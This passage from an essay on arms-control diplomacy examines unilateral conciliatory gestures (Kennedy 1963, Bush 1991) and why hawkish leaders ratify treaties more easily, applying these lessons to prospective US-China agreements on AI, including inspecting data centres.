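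The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in a 1967 article, *The Kennedy Experiment*, that events in 1963 had tested the theory. In a speech at American University on 10 June, Kennedy praised the Soviet people's achievements and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Moscow stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline within two weeks, and on 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. In October Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

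Etzioni recognised that the sacrifices were small. The United States had recently finished a large series of atmospheric tests and had little need for more, and bombers were becoming less important to the Soviet Union. He thought the gestures worked by changing the psychological climate. Initiatives slowed in the autumn as American allies grew nervous and an election approached. Kennedy's assassination in November ended the experiment.

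The timing fits Osgood's theory, but it is a stretch to call this an experiment because there are other good explanations. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months earlier, and Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with China. Kennedy's speech also announced that test-ban talks would open in Moscow, so the two governments had been moving towards a treaty before he took the step.

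President George H. W. Bush's 1991 initiative is in some ways stronger evidence, because it involved thousands of weapons. On 27 September he announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons from overseas and remove others from its ships. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. There was no treaty text, so the two sides didn't have to argue about who had written it. But the Soviet government also had its own reason to gather up its tactical weapons, since the country was falling apart. The arrangement had no inspections, and the American government later complained that it couldn't tell whether Russia had done everything it promised.

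Sometimes the rival doesn't respond, as with Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests. More recently, in April 2022, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles against satellites and invited others to do the same. That December the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China voting against it. All three countries had already tested such weapons, and the United States kept the ability to build them when it gave up tests. Many of the third-party AI texts have likewise won support from most countries but not from the rivals.

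Unilateral steps also create political problems at home, because people who already see the rival as an enemy may expect it to interpret restraint as weakness. They may be right if the rival also sees their state as an enemy. Osgood's condition that the state keep its ability to retaliate is meant to address this, but it also limits how impressive any step can be.

Other countries can detect an atmospheric nuclear test, but they would see no sign that a government had decided not to train a dangerous AI model. A government that announced such a decision would therefore have to offer inspection as well, perhaps by letting foreign experts examine a data centre. The offer has some value even when the rival refuses it, because other states can see which side was willing to be inspected, though this also makes such offers useful as propaganda.

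### Hawks at home

Leaders must overcome suspicion of a proposal at home as well as from the rival. *The Ratification Premium* (2018), by the political scientists Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz, examines why hawkish presidents get arms-control treaties through the Senate more easily than dovish ones. People expect doves to like arms control, so a dove's support for a particular treaty is weak evidence that the treaty is good. A hawk's support is stronger evidence, because people expect hawks to reject bad deals. A dovish president can make up for this by winning over hawkish senators and generals, but doing so takes extra concessions, typically weapons spending, which are the premium in the title.

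Senate votes on the main nuclear treaties fit the argument if party is a rough guide to who is a hawk.

| Treaty and year of the Senate's decision | President whose government signed it | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited Test Ban, 1963** | Kennedy (Democrat) | 80–19 |
| **Non-Proliferation, 1969** | Johnson (Democrat) | 83–15 |
| **Anti-Ballistic Missile, 1972** | Nixon (Republican) | 88–2 |
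| **SALT II** | Carter (Democrat) | Never voted on |
| **Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces, 1988** | Reagan (Republican) | 93–5 |
| **START I, 1992** | G. H. W. Bush (Republican) | 93–6 |
| **START II, 1996** | G. H. W. Bush (Republican) | 87–4 |
| **Comprehensive Test Ban, 1999** | Clinton (Democrat) | 48–51 |
| **Moscow Treaty, 2003** | G. W. Bush (Republican) | 95–0 |
| **New START, 2010** | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 |

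Every treaty that a Republican government signed won more votes than any that a Democratic government signed. The most telling case is START II, which Bush signed just before leaving office. The Senate approved it by 87 to 4 under Clinton, three years before rejecting Clinton's own test-ban treaty. But the treaties had very different terms. The Moscow Treaty required little, while the test ban would have ended American nuclear testing permanently. Party competition may also explain some of the gap, since Republican senators have a reason to deny a Democratic president a success.

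Kennedy and Obama both made concessions while seeking domestic support for arms control treaties. To win the Joint Chiefs' support for the test ban treaty in 1963, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests and readiness to resume atmospheric tests. Obama promised to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the nuclear weapons complex while he sought votes for New START.

Increasing weapons spending to get an arms treaty ratified may undo some of what the treaty was for. A rival that sees the United States do this could reasonably doubt that Washington wants restraint. If adversaries are also less receptive to hawks, as Mattes and Weeks argue, a president might have to choose between the person senators would trust to announce an AI agreement and the person Beijing would trust to announce it.

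By this reasoning, Trump could defend an AI agreement with China more easily than Biden could have, because few Americans think of him as soft on foreign rivals. He would also have to offer other hawks less in return for their support. It is unclear whether the same applies in Beijing. Xi doesn't need the votes of two-thirds of a senate, but he may need the army and the security services to cooperate with inspectors, and outsiders can't see what he would have to promise them.
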